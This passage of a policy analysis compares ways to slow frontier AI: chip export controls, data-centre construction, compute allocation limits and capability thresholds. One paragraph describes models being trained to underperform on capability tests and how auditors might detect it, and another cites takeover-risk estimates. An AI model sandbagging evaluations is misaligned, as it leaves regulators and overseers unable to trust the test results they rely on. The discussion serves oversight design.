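If China's remaining compute grew 2.6-fold a year, like the world's, the delay would be about five months. At 1.6-fold a year, it would be just over ten months, close to what ChinaTalk's model implies for a rule that stopped everything. The delay is therefore longer if China also struggles to make or buy chips.

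The largest unknown is how much rented compute the rule will stop, which accounts for about half the spread in ChinaTalk's results. Chinese companies can still rent chips inside the United States, and the exception for recommender systems could be large. DayOne, which runs the two biggest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from one customer, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Some chips also reach Chinese companies through intermediaries. American authorities are investigating one firm, Megaspeed, that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia's chips. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule consistently.

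Within about ten days of the US export rule, Nvidia had paused server shipments to Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply, according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule* (2026). It was unclear whether the pause was temporary. It also affected data centres with no Chinese customers. Oracle had cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent in early November, before the rule came out, after American officials raised concerns.

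A refusal to license new chips can matter as much as the loss of existing ones. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million Nvidia H200s for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but the Commerce Department returned the applications without acting on them. The chips would have roughly doubled China's rented compute.

### Fewer chips and better methods

A delay in compute doesn't produce an equal delay in capability. Yeni Şafak reports an Epoch AI estimate that freely downloadable ("open") models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Some of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot, but the estimate doesn't directly measure the gap between the United States and China. The leading Chinese companies may also have unreleased models.

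One explanation for the small gap is that a shortage of chips leads developers to find methods that need fewer of them. Many people drew this conclusion in January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and some took the release as evidence that export controls had failed.

Amodei disagreed at the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* reports that he argued better efficiency was no reason to lift the controls, because they would still keep China from buying the millions of chips that later systems would need. His company competes with DeepSeek and benefits from the controls, but his argument is reasonable, because a developer with more chips can use the same efficient methods to train a still better model.

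In his essay about DeepSeek, Amodei wrote that the timing had favoured a company with few chips because reinforcement learning for reasoning was new. Raising spending on it from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, and American companies had not yet had time to spend hundreds of millions. On this account, a chip shortage matters least just after a new method appears and more as everyone scales it up.

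Chinese developers may also have had more advanced chips than the controls were meant to allow. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, which suggests that four Chinese laboratories used Nvidia's Blackwell chips for six leading models. They could get these chips only by renting or smuggling them. If DePue is right, these models are poor evidence of what developers can do without advanced chips.

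The gap is also small partly because followers copy the leaders. If the compute followers need to match a given capability falls tenfold each year, a developer four months behind needs a little under half of what the leader used. At MIRI's much higher estimate of 60-fold a year, it needs about a quarter. A developer could therefore have a large shortage of compute and still be only four months behind.

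The effect of export controls on Chinese companies is only a partial guide to what limits would do to the frontier laboratories. Those laboratories have nobody ahead of them to copy, so they would probably lose more time than Chinese companies do from the same loss of compute. The controls do show that a government can leave companies with fewer chips than they want, and that companies will look for more elsewhere.

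### Fewer data-centre starts

Slower construction would eventually limit everyone's compute. American developers started building 28% less data-centre capacity in the third quarter of 2026 than in the record second quarter. That was still the third-highest quarterly total so far and 55% more than in the same quarter of 2025, according to Cleanview. The number of buildings started fell from 96 to 65, while their average size stayed about the same.

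October was then the second-biggest month on record. If November and December match it, the fourth quarter will reach about 14 gigawatts, a new record. A few large projects can change these totals a lot. A commenter on Cleanview's article points out that the third quarter's decline would have been only 14% if October's three largest buildings had started a month earlier.

Nobody has established why construction slowed. The comment suggests the cause was delays with permits, power and turbines rather than weak demand. Nvidia evidently did not expect demand to fall, because it increased its supply commitments from $279 billion to $390 billion between August and October. Politics may matter more from now on, because nine states, with 41% of the country's planned capacity, have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause on data centres. Most of the promises concern projects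 on which construction has not started.

One slow quarter makes little difference to total capacity. The drop from the second quarter was 3.3 gigawatts, compared with 123 gigawatts already operating or under construction. If the fourth quarter sets a record, most of the delayed data centres will have started only a few months late. Large data centres take one to two years to build, so even that delay will not affect the compute available until late 2027 or 2028.

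Epoch AI has argued that longer lead times will slow the growth of compute even without new rules. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but it needs about half a year to buy tens of thousands and longer to build a site for more. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. Investors also want returns before they pay for the next increase, so longer projects mean slower growth. Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030 if it kept growing about 2.2-fold a year, but that longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

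The slowdown has not appeared yet. OpenAI planned to spend about three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025, so its growth had sped up. One reason may be that a laboratory can rent chips that another company has already installed, as Anthropic did at SpaceX's Colossus 1. Epoch AI also acknowledged that companies can shorten lead times and that SpaceX's laboratory built the first part of that site in 122 days.

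Even if chip fleets grow more slowly, the largest training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, because a laboratory can give them a larger share of its chips. A shortage of data centres would therefore affect experiments and customers before the largest runs, whereas a cap on run size would affect the largest runs first.

### Speed, size and evidence

| | Postponed runs | Restricted chip supply | Fewer data-centre starts |
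|---|---|---|---|
| First effect | At once | Days for new shipments, months for existing data centres | One to two years |
| Likely size | Days to weeks for one laboratory | Up to about ten months in compute by the end of 2028, probably less in capability | A few months' delay for about 3 gigawatts |
| How it can fail | The company resumes, or a rival moves ahead | Licences, exceptions, smuggling, renting elsewhere | Developers catch up in the next quarter |
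| Evidence | The companies' own statements | A model with uncertain inputs, and benchmark comparisons | Monthly satellite counts, but no established cause |

The fastest restraints had the smallest effect, because a laboratory can stop a training run in a day but keeps its chips and can soon resume. Restricting chip supply takes longer, but its effect lasts longer because companies need time to replace the missing chips. A long interruption in construction might have a larger effect than either, but the dip in 2026 was far too short to test this.

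The evidence is strongest where the effect on AI progress is hardest to measure. Cleanview can count foundations from satellite images, but those counts are a poor guide to when a capability will arrive. OpenAI's and Anthropic's delays affected frontier models directly, but outsiders have no independent record of the delays. For export controls, researchers can compare Chinese and American models, but they can't observe how China would have progressed without the controls.

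A capability index is unlikely to show soon whether holding back chips or training runs slowed frontier development. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the frontier gains about 18 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a two-week delay would set it back 0.7 points and a six-week delay about 2. Laboratories release their best models at irregular intervals, often months apart, so a gap of that size would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

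It is also too early to look for a break. OpenAI's largest postponed run was for future versions of Astra, so Astra's scores can't show the effect of the delay. Existing data centres have until February 2027 to apply for licences under the new export rule, and Epoch AI's four-month estimate predates the rule. Anthropic's postponed run won't begin before January. If it takes three months, and further training and testing take a few more, no index could include the resulting model before about the middle of 2027.

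## Proposals to limit a company's whole compute

No government has limited how much compute a frontier laboratory may use for research, and most of the numbers in proposals to do so are guesses. Some proposals would limit research compute across all of a company's chips. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI would prefer to limit what the models can do, regardless of how many chips it took to make them.

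### From a pause to a 5% allowance

The AI Futures Project spent less than a week on its plan for American companies and calls it tentative. The first and simplest step would be a temporary pause, during which a company could use its compute only to serve outside customers. Any chips they didn't need would sit idle. The group thinks the US government could order this today with almost no preparation. Even then, companies could generate training data in advance and save it for later, and their researchers could keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply.

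After the pause, companies would divide their compute as described earlier: at least 70% for outside customers, 25% for published safety research, and 5% for making models more capable. The government would track capabilities with a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, ideally with some private tests that companies couldn't prepare for. It would adjust the percentages if progress was too fast.

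The AI Futures Project is confident that strict limits should start by the time companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start strict limits now, but all want a moderate trial, such as a requirement to devote 5 to 20% of compute to safety.

According to Anthropic's accounts, about a third of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to paying and free users. If 6% of the rest went to safety, as in its sample week in July, safety took about 4% of the total. Under the full split, Anthropic would have to double the share for users, raise the share for safety about sixfold, and cut everything else from around 62% to 5%.

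In Gan's model, the speed of research rises with the square root of compute, so that cut would slow capability research to a little over a quarter of its former speed. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would also advance capabilities, by as much as another 5% of compute would. With that included, capability research would run at about 40% of its former speed.

### What a given percentage would stop

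OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could perform about 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day. If a rule held it to 10% for research, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would still take only

10²⁶ ÷ (0.10 × 4.4 × 10²⁵) ≈ 23 days

provided that OpenAI did no other research in the meantime. The table repeats the calculation for other shares and for a run the size of Grok 4's. The last column uses Gan's model to compare the speed of research with that of a laboratory that spends half its compute on research, as OpenAI did in 2025.

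| Share allowed for research | Days for 10²⁶ FLOP | Days for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.5 | 23 | 100% |
| 20% | 11 | 57 | 63% |
| 10% | 23 | 114 | 45% |
| 5% | 45 | 227 | 32% |
| 1% | 227 | 1,136 | 14% |

Any allocation limit below 50% would have reduced OpenAI's research, but the limit would have to be much lower to rule out large training runs. OpenAI could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in 100 days with about 11% of its fleet, or in a year with about 3%.

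In practice an allocation limit would shrink the largest runs too, because the laboratory also needs compute for experiments. Suppose it is held to 5% and still gives a tenth of that to final runs, as OpenAI did with its research spending in 2024. Final runs would then total about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year, which is less than one run at California's threshold. The laboratory could do one bigger run, but it would have to cut back on experiments.

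The speeds in the table depend on Gan's square-root assumption. If research responds less to compute than Gan assumes, a laboratory with a small allowance would lose less speed.

### A share grows with the fleet

A limit set as a percentage of a company's compute rises whenever the company buys chips, unlike a limit fixed in H100-equivalents. Ten per cent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was 174,000 H100-equivalents. If the fleet tripled every year, 10% would be 1.57 million after two years, or nine tenths of the original fleet. At that growth rate, a laboratory that had cut research from 50% of its compute to 10% would be back to its old amount of research compute after about 18 months.

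| | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet, in H100-equivalents | 1.74 million | 5.2 million | 15.7 million |
| Research compute under a 10% share | 174,000 | 522,000 | 1.57 million |
| Speed under a 10% share, compared with no rule | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Speed under a fixed ceiling, compared with no rule | 45% | 26% | 15% |

The percentage limit keeps the laboratory at a constant fraction of the speed it would have had without the rule, so research still speeds up each year. Under the fixed ceiling, the laboratory falls further behind that speed each year. Because methods also improve, a government that wanted capabilities to grow at a steady rate might have to lower even a fixed ceiling over time.

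A percentage limit also gives companies a reason to buy more chips. Under the 70/25/5 split, a company that wants one more chip for capability research must buy twenty, and use fourteen for customers and five for safety. The purchase is worthwhile if customers pay for most of it. A company short of customers could cut its prices until all fourteen were in use, or give the service away if the rule counted free use. A fixed ceiling creates no such incentive, but someone has to choose the number and defend it every time the industry grows.

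### Limits that tighten later

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a constant percentage has a bigger weakness, which is that most of the delay comes while models are still relatively weak. Delay is more useful later, when mistakes are more dangerous and models can help with safety research. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a blog post by felipecalerof, makes a similar objection to pauses. It proposes layered restrictions on research compute that change over time, along with a tax on deploying models above a given capability.

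The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes that companies move resources away from the riskiest research once models pass set thresholds. This rule would place little burden on companies before then. But someone has to decide which research is riskiest, which is harder for a regulator than counting chip-hours.

The international agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted in 2025 is at the other extreme. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require owners to register any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. At 30% utilisation, 16 H100s would need more than six and a half years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, so nobody could break the cap within a reasonable time on a single unregistered cluster.

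The cap alone would still let a company with a large fleet of chips do a lot of research. OpenAI's fleet could complete 44 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP every day. To slow research on that scale, governments would have to use the register to find the chips and then restrict the work done on them. Small clusters would also remain useful for inventing new methods, as Barnett's count suggests.

### Limiting capability instead of compute

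On 30 November 2026, Amodei set out five principles for a US law on frontier AI. The fifth is to slow the development of the most powerful models. According to UA.News, he considers either limiting the compute that companies devote to advancing capabilities or banning the training and deployment of models that reach a certain capability without adequate safeguards. He prefers the ban.

Under Amodei's plan, a government agency would set the thresholds. He suggests CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models, but proposes no values for the thresholds, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, says in its summary of the plan that the agency could block a model that was too capable for its safeguards, even if the model posed no imminent danger.

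A few hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A laboratory would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the first threshold would concern whether people can still oversee what the models do. Altman and Brockman argue that even an AI with perfectly human values could slip out of control if it became too intelligent for people to understand.

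OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln *p*)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

Perplexity is a convenient measure but inadequate on its own. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate it differently and that it doesn't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Under a limit based only on perplexity, GPT-5 might therefore have counted as less capable than GPT-4.5, and the limit would have worked somewhat like a cap on pretraining. However, OpenAI proposes combining perplexity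 with other tests.

The two plans differ most over who would enforce them. Amodei wants a law, with government agencies or licensed testers able to block a model. OpenAI relies on standards that the laboratories agree on among themselves. Diario TI notes that OpenAI doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it.

A capability limit avoids the problem that laboratories own far more chips than one training run needs. It applies to a model whether it came from one huge run, better methods or a thousand AI agents. But it slows a laboratory only when the safeguards aren't ready. It also doesn't limit research compute, so a laboratory with a blocked model could keep improving its methods and apply all the improvements as soon as the agency let it proceed. And an agency can't test a model before it is trained, so a ban on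 training has to be based on a forecast or on tests of unfinished versions.

Companies could also train a model to underperform on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and having AI systems search the company's research for signs that it trained the model to underperform.

The AI Futures Project would ideally go further than Amodei and limit risk directly. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum. In the group's example, the assessors believe that full-speed development carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover and that regulation could reduce it to about 40% without losing the lead over China. With three frontier companies, this works out to a maximum of roughly 1% per company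 per month, a rate at which the combined risk reaches 40% after about 17 months. The group calls this threshold enormously high.

A risk limit, unlike an allocation limit, would reward a company for using a safer but less efficient design. But it would depend on risk estimates that nobody can check against experience, and companies would press the assessors to lower them. For a first attempt, an allocation limit has the advantage that two honest auditors should arrive at similar numbers.

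### When AI agents do the research

AI agents that do research run as inference, which the 70% minimum is meant to encourage. The AI Futures Project's rule counts only inference for outside customers toward the minimum, so a company's own agents would have to fit within the other 30%. The company could still get around this limit through its customers. An outside firm might buy access to the model, use it to generate training data, and sell the graded results back. The company could also train on its records of what customers had done.

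The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer data. Ideally, auditors working inside the companies would check compliance. The group thinks interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers might be sufficient if the penalties were harsh enough.

Another approach lets agents do research but bars the newest models from it. The AI Futures Project suggests companies should use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Amodei's fourth principle is a waiting period for significantly more capable models, lasting 60 to 90 days unless an agency lengthens it. Anthropic's 14-day rule is a much weaker version.

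The length of the wait makes a big difference. Suppose a laboratory finishes a better model every four months. With a 90-day wait, its researchers would be using the previous model for about three months out of every four. With a nine-month wait, they would always be two or three models behind. In the AI Futures Project's projections, the nine-month rule slows progress less than the allocation limit at low capability levels and more at high ones. This matches the risk better. It also gives people who doubt that AI will speed up research much less reason to oppose the rule, since they would expect it to slow research very little.

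Some evidence suggests that a waiting period would already have an effect. According to Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, the independent evaluator METR found that Anthropic's progress on capabilities had nearly doubled in a year, mainly because the company used its own AI. Anthropic withheld much of the underlying evidence for commercial reasons, so outsiders can't check how much of the increase came from the newest models.

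### Safety research and relabelling

Some safety research takes a lot of compute, so a limit on all research could delay the work that a slowdown is supposed to make time for. If safety research were exempt, a company could classify almost any project as safety research, because most projects mix safety and capability and the company knows far more about its own experiments than a regulator does.

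The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish whatever they do with the 25%. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay for all the chips, but its competitors would also get the results. Auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published the work, which is easier than judging its purpose.

But a company that has to publish everything may keep its best models and methods out of its safety experiments, and the results may be of little use for understanding the systems that matter. The group would exempt some material from publication, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, but give auditors the full records. It would start with a minimum of around 5%, low enough to be harmless if companies wasted or misused all of it, and raise the minimum once the arrangement worked.

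Publication removes most of the private gain from cheating, but the cheating would still speed up the industry. If a fifth of the 25% went to disguised capability work, total capability compute would double from 5% to 10%, and in Gan's model research would speed up by about 41%. Competitors would benefit too, including those in China. Relabelling is therefore a serious objection to a very tight limit, but it matters less for a loose one. If capability research were allowed 30%, the same 5% would speed it up by only about 8%.

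These proposals depend on auditors seeing companies' real records. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators employee-level access, but thezvi reports that they have not fully provided it, partly to protect their intellectual property. A law could compel access, but it would also have to protect the companies' secrets.

### Who would gain from the rules

Critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to suit itself. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, made the charge in 2025. Hot Air argues that Amodei's plan would protect a few large American companies from competition and give power to evaluators with close ties to Anthropic. Amodei replies that the rules would apply entirely or mainly to frontier companies, and that the evaluators could come directly from the government.

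Hot Air also reports a claim that a draft bill from Anthropic's lobbyists set the frontier at 10²⁵ FLOP, about a hundredth of what today's frontier models use. If the claim is right, it supports the critics, because companies far smaller than Anthropic can afford a run that size. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the general charge of regulatory capture. According to UA.News, he argues that capture usually happens over years and behind closed doors, whereas the AI debate is public and voters are wary of the industry.

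The form of the limit matters more for competition than the motives behind it, which are hard to prove. A new company with no product could not give 70% of its chips to outside customers, so it would need an exemption until its fleet reached a certain size. Applying the same percentage to every company would also preserve their current ranking. At the end of 2025, a 10% limit would have allowed OpenAI 174,000 H100-equivalents for research and SpaceXAI 62,000. A fixed ceiling of 62,000 for every company would have removed OpenAI's advantage. The largest laboratories should therefore prefer a percentage if they have to accept a limit.

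Compute limits are also harder for a government to abuse than rules based on risk assessments. The AI Futures Project points out that a percentage limit applies to every frontier company in the same way, whereas an official who disliked one company could pressure the people assessing its risk. Officials could still ignore a violation by a company they favoured, but the group thinks this would be easier to expose than a biased risk assessment.

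### What China would do

An American limit would not bind Chinese companies, and Hot Air concludes that it could not slow AI down at all. When Amodei first called for a slowdown, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry dismissed "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called his essay a "Cold War playbook". These reactions make an early agreement with China look unlikely, though the Chinese government also warns in its safety framework that AI is starting to accelerate its own development.

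The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese companies rely on copying American models and methods. Taken literally, these estimates imply that China would advance during that year at one third to two thirds of the current American pace.

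If so, an American limit would not necessarily let China take the lead quickly. At 45% of the old pace, the United States would stay ahead indefinitely in the slower case and for about three years in the faster one. These estimates are fragile because they assume that China's pace stays constant, but its companies are also trying to automate research and may find more chips. The AI Futures Project thinks that the United States could gain at most about a year by acting alone, and should speed up again if China was about to take the lead.

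If Chinese spies can steal a model soon after an American company trains it, racing ahead gains the United States very little. A slower pace would give the companies time to improve security, and the American lead at the most dangerous capability levels might grow. Amodei wants chip export controls and limits on China's remote access to data centres alongside any domestic law. thezvi agrees that there are other ways to restrain China and thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

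An international agreement could provide years or even decades of extra time, according to the AI Futures Project. It would also need far stronger checks, since a government can hide chips and tamper with equipment in ways a company can't. The longer the agreement lasted, the larger the overhang would be if it collapsed. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats the concentrated supply of chips as an important source of leverage, but is fairly pessimistic about both domestic and international rules, though less so about domestic ones.

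### Who has the authority

None of the existing threshold laws lets an official set a ceiling on research, and the export rule of November 2026 doesn't apply to chips inside the United States. The AI Futures Project believes the federal government could impose some kind of pacing on its own, and mentions the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, as one way to control the supply of compute. It accepts that some of its proposals may need Congress to act, and so might an agency with the power to force companies to accept audits.

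Amodei asks for legislation because one company that refuses to cooperate could endanger everyone. Congress would have to act without much encouragement from President Trump, who has been sceptical of calls to slow down. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the largest developers signed in September, recommends measures similar to embedded evaluators but is voluntary.

States might act before the federal government does. Amodei and thezvi both want any federal law to leave states free to set stricter rules, and the AI Futures Project thinks state enforcement, or an agreement among the companies, could be enough for some of its proposals. A state ceiling on research compute could be hard to enforce, however. California is home to several of the laboratories, but many of their chips are in Texas, Indiana and Tennessee, where California's inspectors would have no obvious right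 to enter the data centers.

A voluntary agreement avoids the legal question but still needs checks. OpenAI makes this point about its own pause in September, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Without shared standards, a laboratory that slows down cannot know whether the others have done the same.
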